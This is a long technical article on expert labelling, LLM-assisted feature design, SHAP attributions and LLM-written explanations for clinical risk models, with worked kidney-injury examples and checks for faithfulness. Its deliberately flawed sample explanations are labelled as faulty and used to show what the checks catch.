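The developer still needs one label per patient. Averaging the two answers is easy, but it gives 25 patients a label halfway between kidney injury and no kidney injury. The averages would look reassuring because A and B report similar overall rates, 45% and 40%, even though they disagree about a quarter of the patients.

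Averaging also discards the reasons for the disagreement. A might measure the rise in creatinine from the last clinic test before surgery, while B measures it from the lowest value during the hospital stay. A label of 0.5 would then be a poor summary, because both nephrologists could be confident but using different definitions of the outcome. One conversation could fix most of the 25 cases. Alternatively, the charts might lack urine output, so that nobody could tell from them whether the kidneys were failing. A label of 0.5 would be a fair summary of that uncertainty.

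Sylolypavan and colleagues show how much such differences can affect a model. Eleven intensive-care consultants (senior doctors) in Glasgow graded the same 60 patient snapshots from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable), based on six variables that included heart rate, blood pressure and adrenaline dose. One consultant gave the middle grade, C, to 3.3% of the snapshots, and another gave it to 36.7%.

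Sylolypavan and colleagues then trained a separate model on each consultant's grades and ran all 11 on 2,600 snapshots from a different data set. Half came from the hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the hour before a patient died. The average kappa between pairs of models was 0.255, so a hospital would have got noticeably different advice if a different consultant had done the labelling. The models agreed less about the patients who left alive (Fleiss' kappa 0.174) than about those who died (0.267).

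They also compared ways of combining the grades. A model trained on the majority vote of all 11 consultants classified about 25% of the new snapshots correctly. They trained another model on the majority vote of only those consultants whose grades were "learnable", meaning that a model trained on those grades could reproduce them well. It classified about 44% correctly.

I wouldn't adopt the learnability filter on this evidence. Both scores are poor, partly because the test treated grade A as "leaves within the hour" and grade E as "dies within the hour", which isn't what the consultants were asked to judge. There were also only 60 training cases. Sylolypavan and colleagues acknowledge that a consultant may be hard to imitate because of either careless grading or subtle reasoning, so the filter could remove the best doctor in the group.

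Their doubts about relying on a "super expert" to settle disputes rest on even weaker evidence. The data were anonymous, so they couldn't tell which consultants were senior. Instead, they checked whether the models that best reproduced their own consultant's grades also did best on the new patients, and found only a loose relationship.

### Settling it and writing it down

For the invented kidney labels, the nephrologists could review the 25 cases they disagreed on together, each giving a reason before hearing the other's. Suppose 18 of the disagreements come from the choice of starting creatinine, and the nephrologists agree on a rule, apply it to all 100 cases, and still disagree about seven. The developer can mark those seven as unresolved and test the model with and without them.

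The hospital should keep the original answers on file next to the settled ones. If a specialist later questions the creatinine rule, the hospital can see which labels depend on it. The file should also name whoever made the final decision, since readers may otherwise guess wrong. In Roller and colleagues' corpus, two physicians annotated the notes, but the first author, who works at a research centre for artificial intelligence, resolved their disagreements.

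### Letting an LLM propose the features

Free-text notes contain far more possible features than specialists could list by hand. *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes HACHI, a method that uses an LLM to search for features. It reads the notes, proposes yes-or-no questions about the patient, answers them for every patient, and keeps the ones that best predict the outcome in a simple weighted model. Clinicians and data scientists review the result and change the instructions for the next round. Each round of review took the team about one to two hours.

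One of their two trials concerns kidney injury after general surgery. The team included an anaesthetist and used notes written before the operation for 800 patients who developed the injury and 800 who didn't.

| Round | What the team changed | AUC, first period | AUC, later patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing (standard instructions) | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 2 | Added the type of surgery, asked for more specific features, supplied the clinician's suggestions | 0.70 | 0.77 |
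| 3 | Required precise definitions, added medications | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The standard instructions had told the LLM to consider only the patient's characteristics, and the team pointed out that the type of surgery often matters more. That round of feedback brought most of the improvement. In the third round, "tachycardia" became a heart rate above 100 or palpitations, so that two clinicians would be more likely to give the same answer. Feng and colleagues suggest that the added precision also improved the predictions, but the results for later patients don't support this. For comparison, a model built from a single list of 30 predictors, supplied by an AI tool for medical questions, reached 0.70 and then 0.67.

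The other trial, on brain injury in children, shows that specialists can notice problems that a performance score doesn't reveal. The first model had an excellent AUC of 0.92, but one of its features was whether the note mentioned the Glasgow Coma Scale, a score for consciousness. That mention reflects how staff write notes more than the child's condition. Another feature was a brain bleed, which doctors usually discover from the scan that the model was supposed to help them decide whether to order. Many of the children had arrived from other hospitals already diagnosed. The team removed patients who already had scan results and told the LLM to ask about the patient, not the note.

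These are retrospective results from one institution, and no other team tried the same task, so it's hard to tell how much the results depended on these particular clinicians.

### When the suggestion comes first

An LLM that proposes labels can make specialists seem to agree more than they do. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowdworkers labeled the themes in excerpts from community conversations, mostly about health and vaccines. The majority vote of five unaided workers included 40% of the labels GPT-4 had suggested. Among workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions first, the figure was 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. Telling workers the suggestions came from an AI didn't prevent the increase.

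The suggestions made the workers more confident but no faster. They also made GPT-4 look much more accurate. Its F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels it had influenced.

If both nephrologists saw the same suggestion before labelling a case, their kappa would probably rise as well, without either of them understanding the patient any better. The effect may well be smaller than in the experiment, which didn't include experts, because deciding whether a kidney has failed is less subjective than choosing a theme for a conversation. Still, an easy precaution is to have the specialists label a set of cases on their own before they see the LLM's suggestions.

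The same applies to lists of criteria. For *T-FIX*, a test of LLM explanations, Havaldar, You and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to search the literature and draft the criteria that experts use for a task such as predicting sepsis. Experts then deleted, added and corrected items. This saved them time, but it also meant that they started from the LLM's description of their field.

### Turning the criteria into a test

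Once the experts have agreed on the criteria, T-FIX can score new explanations without them. An LLM splits an explanation into single claims, discards those the patient's data don't support, and groups the rest under the criteria they relate to. It then rates how well each group matches its criterion: 1 for a complete match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for no match. Each claim gets the highest rating among its groups, discarded claims get 0, and the explanation's score is the average across all its claims. An explanation with one completely matching claim, one partially matching claim and one irrelevant claim would score 0.5.

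Havaldar and colleagues tested six LLMs with four styles of prompt. Scores for sepsis ranged from 0.30 to 0.56, while those for judging politeness in conversations reached 0.90. Higher scores mostly weren't associated with more accurate predictions. An expert who checked the sepsis results objected that the LLMs' explanations included risk factors, such as old age, which aren't diagnostic criteria. Roller and colleagues' labels for causes and symptoms would help separate the two.

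The scoring needs more checking. Machine-learning PhD students who were also authors did the main validation on 35 explanations, and their kappa for the final ratings was 0.405. Havaldar and colleagues describe agreement across the stages as moderate to substantial, but 0.405 is weak on Sylolypavan and colleagues' scale.

For the invented kidney tool, a high score could also be misleading, because T-FIX scores explanations on the reasons experts would use, and the model may have used others. The false sentence about low blood pressure could get full marks if the LLM had the anaesthetic record and found a dip in it. The true sentence about overnight blood tests would get 0 unless the specialists had included the count in their criteria.

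### Patterns that specialists don't recognise

Specialists can also reject a pattern that is real. In the brain-injury trial, one version of the model treated a normal coma score as a sign of higher risk. The data scientists then changed the method to accept a feature only if its direction matched the LLM's prediction on medical grounds. The AUC stayed at 0.90, so the rule doesn't seem to have reduced performance there. But a rule like this automatically excludes every feature that contradicts the prediction, including any that are discoveries, and in this case the prediction came from the LLM rather than the clinicians.

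The team handled another surprise better. The final model included "head trauma" as a feature, which looks useless because every child in the data had a suspected head injury. The team read the LLM's answers and found that in about 5% of cases nobody had seen what happened to the child, so trauma was only a suspicion. The feature made sense, so they kept it.

Forcing data into familiar categories also reduces a model's performance, though perhaps only slightly. When Caruana and colleagues replaced continuous values such as age with ranges defined by medical experts, the AUC fell by about 0.01.

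Testing an odd pattern on another hospital's patients will filter out chance findings, but it wouldn't have revealed the asthma problem, because that pattern would reappear wherever doctors send asthmatic patients to intensive care. The specialists also have to ask what care these patients received and whether the tool would change it. Until they find out, the feature record can list the pattern as unexplained and describe the association without giving a medical reason for it.

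Deleting the feature may not remove all of its signal, because a retrained model may pick up some of it from correlated features. The developer can still measure how much worse the model performs without it. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, for example, includes separate analyses of how much its model's predictions depend on the pattern of testing. If the invented kidney model performs nearly as well without the overnight count, the nephrologists should probably drop the count, given its sensitivity to ward routine. If the model performs much worse, they have a harder choice, and the record should include who made it.

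## Turning the model's output into text

After specialists record what each feature means, software can combine their records with one patient's numbers to produce sentences. Many errors in these sentences come from misreading the numbers, so it helps to know exactly what an attribution measures.

### How SHAP divides the credit

SHAP uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a group's winnings among its members. Here the members are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for this patient and its average output. SHAP adds the features one at a time, measures how much each one changes the output, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

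The order in which features are added matters because features overlap. Suppose the invented kidney model uses only creatinine and vancomycin, which together raise the output by 1.25. If creatinine is added first, it raises the output by 0.90 and vancomycin raises it by another 0.35. If vancomycin is added first, it raises the output by 0.55 and creatinine raises it by another 0.70. Averaging the two orders gives 0.80 for creatinine and 0.45 for vancomycin, which still add up to 1.25.

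For a model with $M$ features, which together form the set $N$, the SHAP value of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

$S$ is a set of features that have already joined. $v(S)$ is the model's average output when those features have this patient's values and the rest have values from other patients. The square brackets contain the change in $v$ when $j$ joins, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$. With four features there are 24 orders, and $j$ comes first in six of them, so the change when $j$ joins first gets a weight of 6/24.

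The contributions always add up to the prediction. Khalid, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, rely on this rule to explain a model that detects abnormal heartbeats in an electrocardiogram (ECG). For a single patient it says

$$f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_{j=1}^{M}\phi_j$$

where $\phi_0$ is the average output.

Some attributions described as SHAP break the rule. Wang, Jian and Wu (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support*, predicted which patients would have poor pain control after abdominal surgery. They call their attributions SHAP-based, but their formula replaces one feature's value at random and records how far the prediction moves. In the two-feature example, this would give creatinine about 0.70 and vancomycin about 0.35, a total of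 only 1.05. Writing that these two factors account for the whole increase would then contradict the numbers.

### The invented patient in log-odds

Khalid and colleagues' contributions are in log-odds, as they are for many medical models. The odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. A 10% risk means odds of 1 to 9, or log-odds of −2.197. For the full invented model, with all four features, the sum looks like this:

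| | Contribution | Running total | Same total as a risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average patient | | −2.197 | 10.0% |
| Rise in creatinine | +0.80 | −1.397 | 19.8% |
| Vancomycin | +0.45 | −0.947 | 27.9% |
| Overnight blood tests | +0.30 | −0.647 | 34.4% |
| Age | −0.20 | −0.847 | 30.0% |

The last step back to a percentage is $1/(1+e^{0.847})=0.30$. (Strictly, the baseline is the average of all patients' log-odds, which needn't convert to exactly the average risk. The invented numbers ignore the difference.)

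The number of percentage points a feature appears to add in the last column depends on its place in the table. Vancomycin takes the risk from 19.8% to 27.9%, about eight points, but if it had come first, the same +0.45 would have taken the risk from 10% to 14.8%, about five points. Vancomycin multiplies the odds by 1.57 in either position, but few surgeons think in odds, and a reader could easily take +0.45 to mean 45%. So the text should probably give each feature's direction and rank and leave out its number.

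Age also causes a problem if the tool displays only the three largest contributions. Age would be left out, and the screen would show only factors that raise the model's output.

### From numbers to sentences

The invented tool could produce its text in five steps:

1. The software collects the risk, the average, and each feature's value and SHAP value, and marks anything missing.
2. It adds the permitted and forbidden wording from the feature records.
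3. It adds general instructions about what the text must and must not contain.
4. An LLM writes the text.
5. If the LLM's text fails a check or doesn't arrive, the software displays a text built from the approved templates.

After the second step, the input for the invented patient might be:

| Item | Value | SHAP value | Note for the writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | Rose from 80 to 98 µmol/L | +0.80 | A sign of kidney trouble, not a cause |
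| Vancomycin | Yes | +0.45 | Don't suggest stopping it |
| Overnight blood tests | 6 | +0.30 | Staff behaviour |
| Age | 52 | −0.20 | Lowered the estimate |
| Vancomycin blood level | Not measured | None | The model doesn't use it |

Khalid and colleagues give their LLM similar input: the model's label and confidence, the baseline, and the top few features, each with its measured value, SHAP value and sign. The LLM must produce the decision, the ranked reasons, a short clinical interpretation and a caution, in that order.

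Some developers give the LLM more information. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Enhance Machine Learning Interpretability and Predictive Performance*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2025) predicted which mental health patients would return to an emergency department within 30 days. They also gave their LLM statistics for the whole patient group so that it could describe how unusual a patient was. This context is useful, but the LLM may present any extra fact in the prompt as a reason for the model's prediction. The last row of the invented input shows how to label such a fact.

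Instructions to the LLM differ most on whether it may use outside knowledge. Khalid and colleagues told their LLM to use only the evidence supplied and to add no unsupported diagnoses. *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues, 2026) describes a diabetes system whose LLM first retrieves passages from a medical reference library. One of the prompts gives the LLM the model's prediction and the features that most influenced it, then invites the LLM to use "any relevant medical background knowledge". A doctor might well prefer the richer text, but outside knowledge could also introduce a false reason, such as low blood pressure in the kidney alert.

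The LLM doesn't always follow the stricter instruction. In one of Khalid and colleagues' examples, the model labelled a heartbeat "anomaly" with 92% confidence. The LLM wrote that the wide, abnormal shape was a strong indicator of a premature ventricular contraction, a type of extra beat. The diagnosis fits the beat, but it is more specific than the label the LLM was supposed to explain.

Instructions should also require the LLM to cite the patient's actual values. When Zhu and colleagues gave their LLM no attributions, its texts matched the direction of the predicted risk 92.9% of the time, but scored only 0.14 out of 1 for citing specific values.

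The check in the last step could use the simple design from *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026). An LLM extracts each feature's rank, sign and value from the finished text, a rule-based program compares them with the SHAP table, and any mismatch goes back to the writer for correction. The kidney tool could allow one correction and use the template if the text still fails. It should also use the template whenever the model includes a feature that has no record yet.

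Mannocci and colleagues handle doubt differently, by having an LLM make its own diabetes prediction and displaying its explanation only if that prediction matches the main model's. The explanation covers only the LLM's prediction, because its prompt contains neither the main model's prediction nor its attributions. The main model may have reached the same answer for other reasons, so this check doesn't ensure that the explanation applies to it.

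The filter doesn't remove many wrong answers either. The main model was right for 75% of test patients and the LLM for 71%, and they agreed on 82%, so both were right for about 64% and both wrong for about 18%. Among patients who get an explanation, the model is right about 78% of the time, compared with 75% overall, so more than a fifth of the explanations would support a wrong prediction.

### One patient, three texts

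Here is the invented patient's text from templates:

> The patient's estimated risk of acute kidney injury within 72 hours of surgery is 30%, compared with an average of 10% for surgical patients here. The estimate is higher partly because creatinine rose from 80 to 98 µmol/L, the patient is receiving vancomycin, and staff ordered 6 blood tests overnight. The patient's age (52) is one factor that lowers the estimate. The patient's vancomycin blood level has not been measured, and the model does not use it.

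A good LLM version might read:

> This patient's estimated risk of acute kidney injury within 72 hours of surgery is 30%, compared with an average of 10%. A rise in creatinine from 80 to 98 µmol/L raised the estimate most, followed by vancomycin treatment and the six blood tests staff ordered overnight. The patient's age, 52, lowered it slightly. There is no vancomycin blood level, and the model doesn't use one.

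The first is repetitive, but specialists have approved every sentence in it, and its wording will stay the same. The second is easier to read and gives the reasons in order of size.

A flawed LLM version could be just as fluent:

> This patient is at high risk of acute kidney injury. Vancomycin is damaging the kidneys, as the rise in creatinine shows. Drug levels are normal. The patient's age, 52, adds to the risk. Stopping vancomycin would reduce the risk by 45%.

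| Sentence | Fault |
|---|---|
| "This patient is at high risk..." | The 30% and the 10% average have disappeared |
| "Vancomycin is damaging the kidneys..." | Two separate attributions have become one story about cause and effect |
| "Drug levels are normal." | Nobody measured the level |
| "At 52, age adds to the risk." | Age lowered the estimate |
| "Stopping vancomycin would reduce the risk by 45%." | An attribution has become a treatment effect, and log-odds have become a percentage |
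| (Nothing about blood tests) | The text omits the third-largest contribution |

A surgeon who read only this text might not notice any of the six faults, because together they make a familiar clinical story.

The mistake about age resembles one found in research on credit scoring. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) found that LLMs reported at least 90% of feature values correctly but sometimes reversed the direction of a feature's effect. In one data set this happened mainly with facts that sound bad but had counted in the applicant's favour, such as having no checking account. Medical texts link age to a higher risk of kidney injury, so an LLM trained on them may write that age raised the risk even when the table shows that it lowered it.

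### Causes and treatment targets

Changing "raised the estimate" to "raised the risk" turns a statement about association into a causal claim. People make this mistake as readily as LLMs. Wang, Jian and Wu forbade their LLM to make causal claims, yet in their results section they describe early pain as one of the "genuine clinical determinants" of later poor pain control. In their limitations section, they warn against interpreting the predictors as causes.

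Their data show why the warning is needed. They counted pain control as poor if the patient had significant pain on moving at 24 hours or if staff had given extra painkillers. When they counted only the pain, the new feature ranking had almost no correlation with the original (−0.086), and the AUC of their main model fell from 0.799 to 0.566. An AUC of 0.566 is barely better than chance, so the new ranking may be mostly noise. But in the original model, the early pain scores may also have partly predicted whether staff would give extra painkillers. An explanation should therefore state the outcome precisely, and "risk of severe pain" would be the wrong name for what the original model predicts.

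The next step is from cause to treatment. If the software changed "vancomycin: yes" to "no", the invented estimate might fall from 30% to about 21%, partly because most patients who don't receive vancomycin don't have the infections that call for it.

One such feature in Wang, Jian and Wu's model is which of two opioids the patient received. Pain control was poor in 68.3% of patients on tilidine and 48.5% of those on oxycodone. The gap remained after the researchers matched patients on measured characteristics, but doctors had chosen the drugs, so unmeasured differences between patients could explain it. The researchers do not claim that tilidine caused the worse results. A text that lists tilidine as a reason for a high risk will still suggest a change of drug to most readers, even if it contains no advice.

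Other developers want the LLM to give advice. In *Enhancing large language model clinical support information*, Yeh, Yang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to turn a prediction of death in intensive care into a report with recommended tests, treatment and follow-up. They suggest that SHAP values helped it propose more targeted management, and they may be right, but attributions are a risky guide to treatment. Suppose a high dose of noradrenaline, a drug that supports blood pressure, raised a patient's predicted risk of death. The dose would be high because the patient was very ill, and reducing it could be fatal. GPT-4o can very likely identify this problem with noradrenaline, but it is less likely to identify a local habit such as the overnight blood tests.

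### Missing values

*Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (Bateni and Abdolali, 2026) provides the best evidence on what happens to missing values, although the study was designed to test something else. Its system estimates the risk of appendicitis in children. An LLM extracts the features from a doctor's note, a conventional model calculates the risk, and the LLM then summarises the result.

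They had no real notes, so they filled in a template from each child's record and had a small LLM, Llama-3.1-8B, reword it. They instructed it to preserve every clinical fact. When they compared 31 of the reworded notes with the records, about 3.4% of the facts were wrong or absent. The errors were spread across 17 of the 31 notes, and most were omissions or contradictions. In one case a missing value became zero, and in a smaller check of notes from a second hospital, a "no" became "normal". A sample note in the paper also gives a white-cell count of 7.7 per microlitre, a thousandth of the real figure, though this mistake could have come from the template.

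A current LLM would probably make fewer of these errors. The task is still a fair test, because a hospital using an LLM to make explanation text read more smoothly would want it to reword a template without changing the facts.

A value can also be missing for more than one reason. In Bateni and Abdolali's system, software deletes implausible values, such as a temperature above 42°C, and the model then treats them as missing. A missing temperature might mean that nobody took it or that somebody mistyped it. If the text reports it as "normal", the treating clinician won't know about either possibility and has no reason to check.

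### What "high risk" leaves out

Replacing 30% with "high risk" removes information that the surgeon needs. How often a high-risk alert is right depends on the alert's accuracy and also on how common the condition is:

$$\text{share of alerts that are right}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times p}{\text{sensitivity}\times p+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-p)}$$

Sensitivity is the share of affected patients who trigger an alert, specificity is the share of unaffected patients who don't, and $p$ is the share of all patients who are affected. Suppose the invented model has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.85, and two hospitals each use it for 10,000 patients:

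| | Hospital where 10% are affected | Hospital where 3% are affected |
|---|---|---|
| Affected patients | 1,000 | 300 |
| Correct alerts | 800 | 240 |
| False alerts | 1,350 | 1,455 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 37% | 14% |

The same on-screen text would be right more than a third of the time in the first hospital and about one time in seven in the second.

The 37% is an average over everyone above the threshold, so it doesn't replace the individual patient's 30%. But if the second hospital installed the model without recalibrating it, the individual figures would probably be too high for most patients, and printing them as percentages would make them look precise.

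Bateni and Abdolali's results show the effect in real patients. In Regensburg, 43% of the children in the test group had appendicitis, and 75% of the system's positive results were right. In Düsseldorf, 76% had appendicitis, and 83% of positive results were right, even though specificity fell from 76% in Regensburg to 39%. The share of correct positive results rose because more of the children had appendicitis. If the rate in Düsseldorf had also been 43%, about 53% of positive results would have been right. The wording Bateni and Abdolali propose, "High risk: consider surgical consultation", would have been the same in all three cases. They advise treating the scores as a ranking of patients until someone has checked the percentages locally.

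Doctors also attach quite different percentages to the same word, such as "likely", as surveys have repeatedly found since the 1980s. What a label means depends on the setting too. Wang, Jian and Wu call a predicted risk of 55.8% "intermediate", which is reasonable for their patients, since 58.4% of them had poor pain control. In the kidney example, 30% counts as high because it is three times the average. A surgeon who uses both tools on the same ward could assume that the "intermediate" risk is lower than the "high" one.

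A better sentence would be "Of 100 patients with this estimate, about 30 are expected to develop kidney injury, compared with 10 of 100 surgical patients overall." If the hospital also wants a label, it can print the definition beside it, as in "high (above 20%)".

### Ratings of the text and tests of decisions

| System | What the LLM received | What it had to avoid | How the developers tested the text |
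|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis, Bateni and Abdolali | The risk score and the checked features | Definitive diagnoses and treatment orders | They didn't test it |
| ECG, Khalid and colleagues | Label, confidence, baseline and top SHAP values | Anything beyond the supplied evidence | 12 cardiologists rated sample reports |
| Pain after surgery, Wang, Jian and Wu | Feature values, predicted risk and attributions | New diagnoses, treatment advice, causal claims | They compared each text with the numbers by hand |
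| Deaths in intensive care, Yeh and colleagues | Feature values, predicted risk and SHAP values | No ban on advice, which the prompt requested | Another LLM scored the reports |
| Diabetes, Mannocci and colleagues | Patient's features and retrieved medical passages | Vagueness: the prompt demanded a definite answer | They measured only the LLM's predictions |
| Return to emergency department, Ahmed and colleagues | SHAP values, group statistics and patient data | No bans described | Two experts checked 100 texts |

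None of the six teams tested whether the text changed clinicians' decisions, let alone corrected wrong ones.

Ahmed and colleagues report the most reassuring results on accuracy. Their experts found no errors in 99 of the 100 texts, and in the other the LLM had written 92 instead of 93. With only 100 texts, the true error rate could still be about 5%.

The cardiologists' ratings are harder to interpret. Eleven of the 12 agreed that the reports increased their trust in the model, and nine would have been comfortable using it as a diagnostic aid. Khalid and colleagues describe showing the cardiologists representative normal and abnormal beats, but don't mention including any wrong predictions. Greater trust is only useful if cardiologists trust the model less when it is wrong, and this survey couldn't show whether they did.

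Yeh and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison. For each of 120 intensive-care admissions, they had GPT-4o write reports from the patient's feature values alone, from the feature values and predicted risk, or from the feature values, predicted risk and SHAP values. They tested each set of inputs with three styles of prompt. They scored the reports with IMPACT, a 25-item scale with a maximum of 100 points, covering qualities such as precision, applicability and comprehensiveness.

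| Prompt | Feature values only | With predicted risk | With risk and SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 68.4 | 68.8 | 69.8 |
| Detailed instructions | 72.3 | 73.1 | 77.6 |
| Five-turn conversation | 88.6 | 89.6 | 89.8 |

Adding the model's output raised the score by one to five points, while changing from the simple prompt to the conversation raised it by about 20. An LLM can evidently write a report that scores 88.6 without seeing the predictive model's output. This is useful to a hospital that wants a general summary of the patient, but it makes a high score weak evidence that a report gives a good explanation of the model's estimate.

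Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the scores in this comparison. It had agreed closely with clinicians on 90 earlier reports (an intraclass correlation of 0.979, where 1 is perfect agreement). But those reports came from the same three prompts, which differed enough in quality to make agreement fairly easy. Yeh and colleagues add that two LLMs may agree because they share training data or biases.

Readers tend to prefer sentences to SHAP values. In *NEURON*, LLM narratives scored 0.81 out of 1 on criteria meant to reflect human judgement, compared with 0.56 for the SHAP output alone, and they still mentioned features that carried 94% of the total attribution. There is less evidence about decisions, but *Reverse Probing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Hur and colleagues as showing that natural-language explanations work better than raw SHAP scores for clinical decision-making.

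## Checking that the text matches the model

A report can please 11 of 12 cardiologists, or earn nearly 90 points from an LLM judge, without anyone having compared it with the model it explains. That comparison takes six checks, listed here roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

1. Every number in the text matches its source.
2. Every direction matches the sign of the attribution.
3. The text mentions the main contributors.
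4. The text asserts nothing that was absent from the input.
5. Changing an input changes the text as it should.
6. A specialist reads a sample.

Suppose an LLM wrote this about the invented kidney patient:

> The estimated risk of acute kidney injury within 72 hours of surgery is 30%, so this patient will most likely avoid it. The main reason for the estimate is the rise in creatinine from 80 to 89 µmol/L. Vancomycin and the patient's age (52) also raised the estimate. Low blood pressure during the operation may have contributed.

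Each check finds a different fault:

| Check | Fault it finds here | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Creatinine rose to 98, not 89 | Vague words used in place of numbers |
| Directions | Age lowered the estimate | A correct direction worded as a cause |
| Main contributors | The six overnight blood tests are missing | Errors in what the text does mention |
| Nothing absent | The model has no blood-pressure input | False links between facts that are all in the input |
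| Changed input | The LLM calls creatinine the main reason for every patient | Faults that appear only with inputs nobody tried |
| Specialist's sample | "Will most likely avoid it" hides a risk three times the average | Rare faults |

A surgeon could find the wrong creatinine value by opening the chart, but would probably notice none of the others.

### Numbers and directions

A short script can check the numbers by extracting every figure from the text and looking for it in the input. An LLM is a poor substitute for this script. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted errors in 416 records of an AI agent's work with patient data and asked six LLM judges to find them. Wrongly reported clinical values were the hardest errors to detect, and showing the judges the agent's reasoning made them worse at detecting them. Judges combined with a rule-based checker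 that could read the full patient record caught 97% of the planted errors.

But wrong numbers are less common than wrong directions or rankings. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* began with 100 LLM texts that explained SHAP tables, 40 of them about diabetes or stroke. Each text covered four features. Of the 400 features, 4 had the wrong value, 17 had the wrong direction, and 40 were in the wrong place in the ranking. Thirty-one texts had at least one fault, and a number check alone would have passed at least 27 of them. The scoring also treated vague words such as "many" as correct, so a text could get a perfect score for values without giving any numbers.

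Directions are harder to check, because software has to work out what a sentence claims before comparing it with the sign of the feature's contribution. Templates avoid this step because specialists fix the direction of each sentence in advance. Otherwise, an LLM usually extracts the claims, but it sometimes misreads them, especially when a text ranks features with words like "slightly" and "minor".

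An LLM may reverse the direction of a factor's effect when that direction contradicts common sense, as with age in the kidney example. In a model of exam results, a lack of family support raised one student's predicted chance of passing, but the LLM wrote that it lowered the chance.

A credit-risk system with the same design made a worse error. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, gave a 2.7-billion-parameter LLM the largest contributions to a prediction, with their signs, and asked for a short explanation. The applicant earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow the same amount, and the predictive model put the chance of default at 94%. The size of the loan was by far the largest contribution, but the LLM never mentioned it. Instead, it attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and plan to spend the money on a business venture, all of which had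 lowered the estimate. This is one case from a small LLM, so it doesn't establish a failure rate, but it shows that putting the signs in the prompt isn't enough. The check on directions and the check on main contributors would each have blocked the text.

Software can send a faulty text back for revision. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, the best arrangement, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, cut the number of faulty texts from about 30 to three. The same LLM extracted the claims for the final count, so the count left out any faults it couldn't detect. Adding a step to improve the flow of the prose raised the number to 25 to 28. That step sometimes suggested grouping similar features, which disrupted the ranking, or reversing a feature's direction to fit common sense. The checks should therefore run after all the polishing.

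### What the text leaves out

One way to measure omissions is to add up the absolute SHAP values and find what share belongs to features the text mentions. For the invented patient, the total is 0.80 + 0.45 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 1.75. The faulty text leaves out only the blood tests, so it covers 1.45 / 1.75, or 83%, which is fairly high for a text with six faults. The text would fail a stricter rule requiring the three largest contributors to appear, because the blood tests are the third largest.

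*NEURON*'s narratives covered 94% by a similar measure. The project predicted which intensive-care patients with acute heart failure would die in hospital. Its developers gave a 14-billion-parameter LLM the SHAP results, the patient's values and notes, related medical terms, and a reference list of danger thresholds for the 18 main features. Code had already written the contributions and values into the prompt, which must have made good coverage easier.

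The developers generated the narrative 30 times from one fixed set of inputs. A different LLM then scored the narratives, along with a plain-text version of the SHAP output, from 0 to 1:

| Quality | SHAP as text | LLM narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Helps the reader make sense of the prediction | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| Usefulness | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Plausibility | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Faithfulness | 0.75 | 0.76 |
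| Overall | 0.56 | 0.81 |

The narratives scored far higher than the SHAP text for interpretability and about the same for faithfulness. The SHAP text's faithfulness score of 0.75 is strange, because that text was just the attributions written out. Small variations in the SHAP values between runs may partly explain the score, but it also raises doubts about whether the judge could recognise faithfulness at all.

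The 94% needs care too, because a feature counts as covered once the narrative names it. When the developers also required the right value and direction, the score fell to 72%. (They compared the narratives with slightly different SHAP values from those in the prompt, so the LLM may not be to blame for all of the difference.)

The LLM also added information that it couldn't have got from its inputs, despite explicit rules against this. A smaller LLM sometimes wrote that the patient was receiving dobutamine and dopamine, two drugs that support the heart, when the input recorded neither drug as being given. Coverage doesn't detect additions like these. Clinicians had not yet assessed the narratives, so the evidence that they are easier to interpret comes entirely from an LLM.

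In Zhu and colleagues' intensive-care study, by contrast, neither of the two systems received the attributions. Their overlap score divides the number of features that appear in both the text and the model's top three by the number that appear in either. A text that named three features, one of them in the model's top three, would score 1/5, or 0.2. Both systems averaged less than that, with 0.17 for the single LLM and 0.08 for the four-step pipeline.

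The pipeline looked better in most ways a reader would notice. It drew on guidelines far more than the single LLM did, mentioned the patient's own data in 86% of cases compared with 64%, and scored slightly higher for plausibility. But it matched the direction of the predicted risk less often, in 79% of cases compared with 93%. With only 14 cases, chance could explain the differences in overlap and direction, so the pipeline may not have been less faithful. There is no sign that it was more faithful, though, and extra steps can't recover attributions that none of them received.

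### What the text adds

Software can easily check whether the text leaves out a feature, because the SHAP table lists them all, but invented statements are harder to catch because they could be about anything.

Turab, Vavekanand and Fatima (2026), in *BreastXAgent*, tried a list of forbidden phrases. Their system sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density and produces a heatmap of the regions that influenced the result. An LLM then writes a report. It receives the heatmap's file name but not the image, so anything it writes about what the heatmap shows is a guess. They compared five ways of producing reports on 160 images:

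| Method | Over-claimed about the heatmap | Made unsupported clinical claims | Passed all safety checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template, no LLM | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| LLM without controls | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| LLM with a strict prompt | 12.5% | 6.3% | 81.3% |
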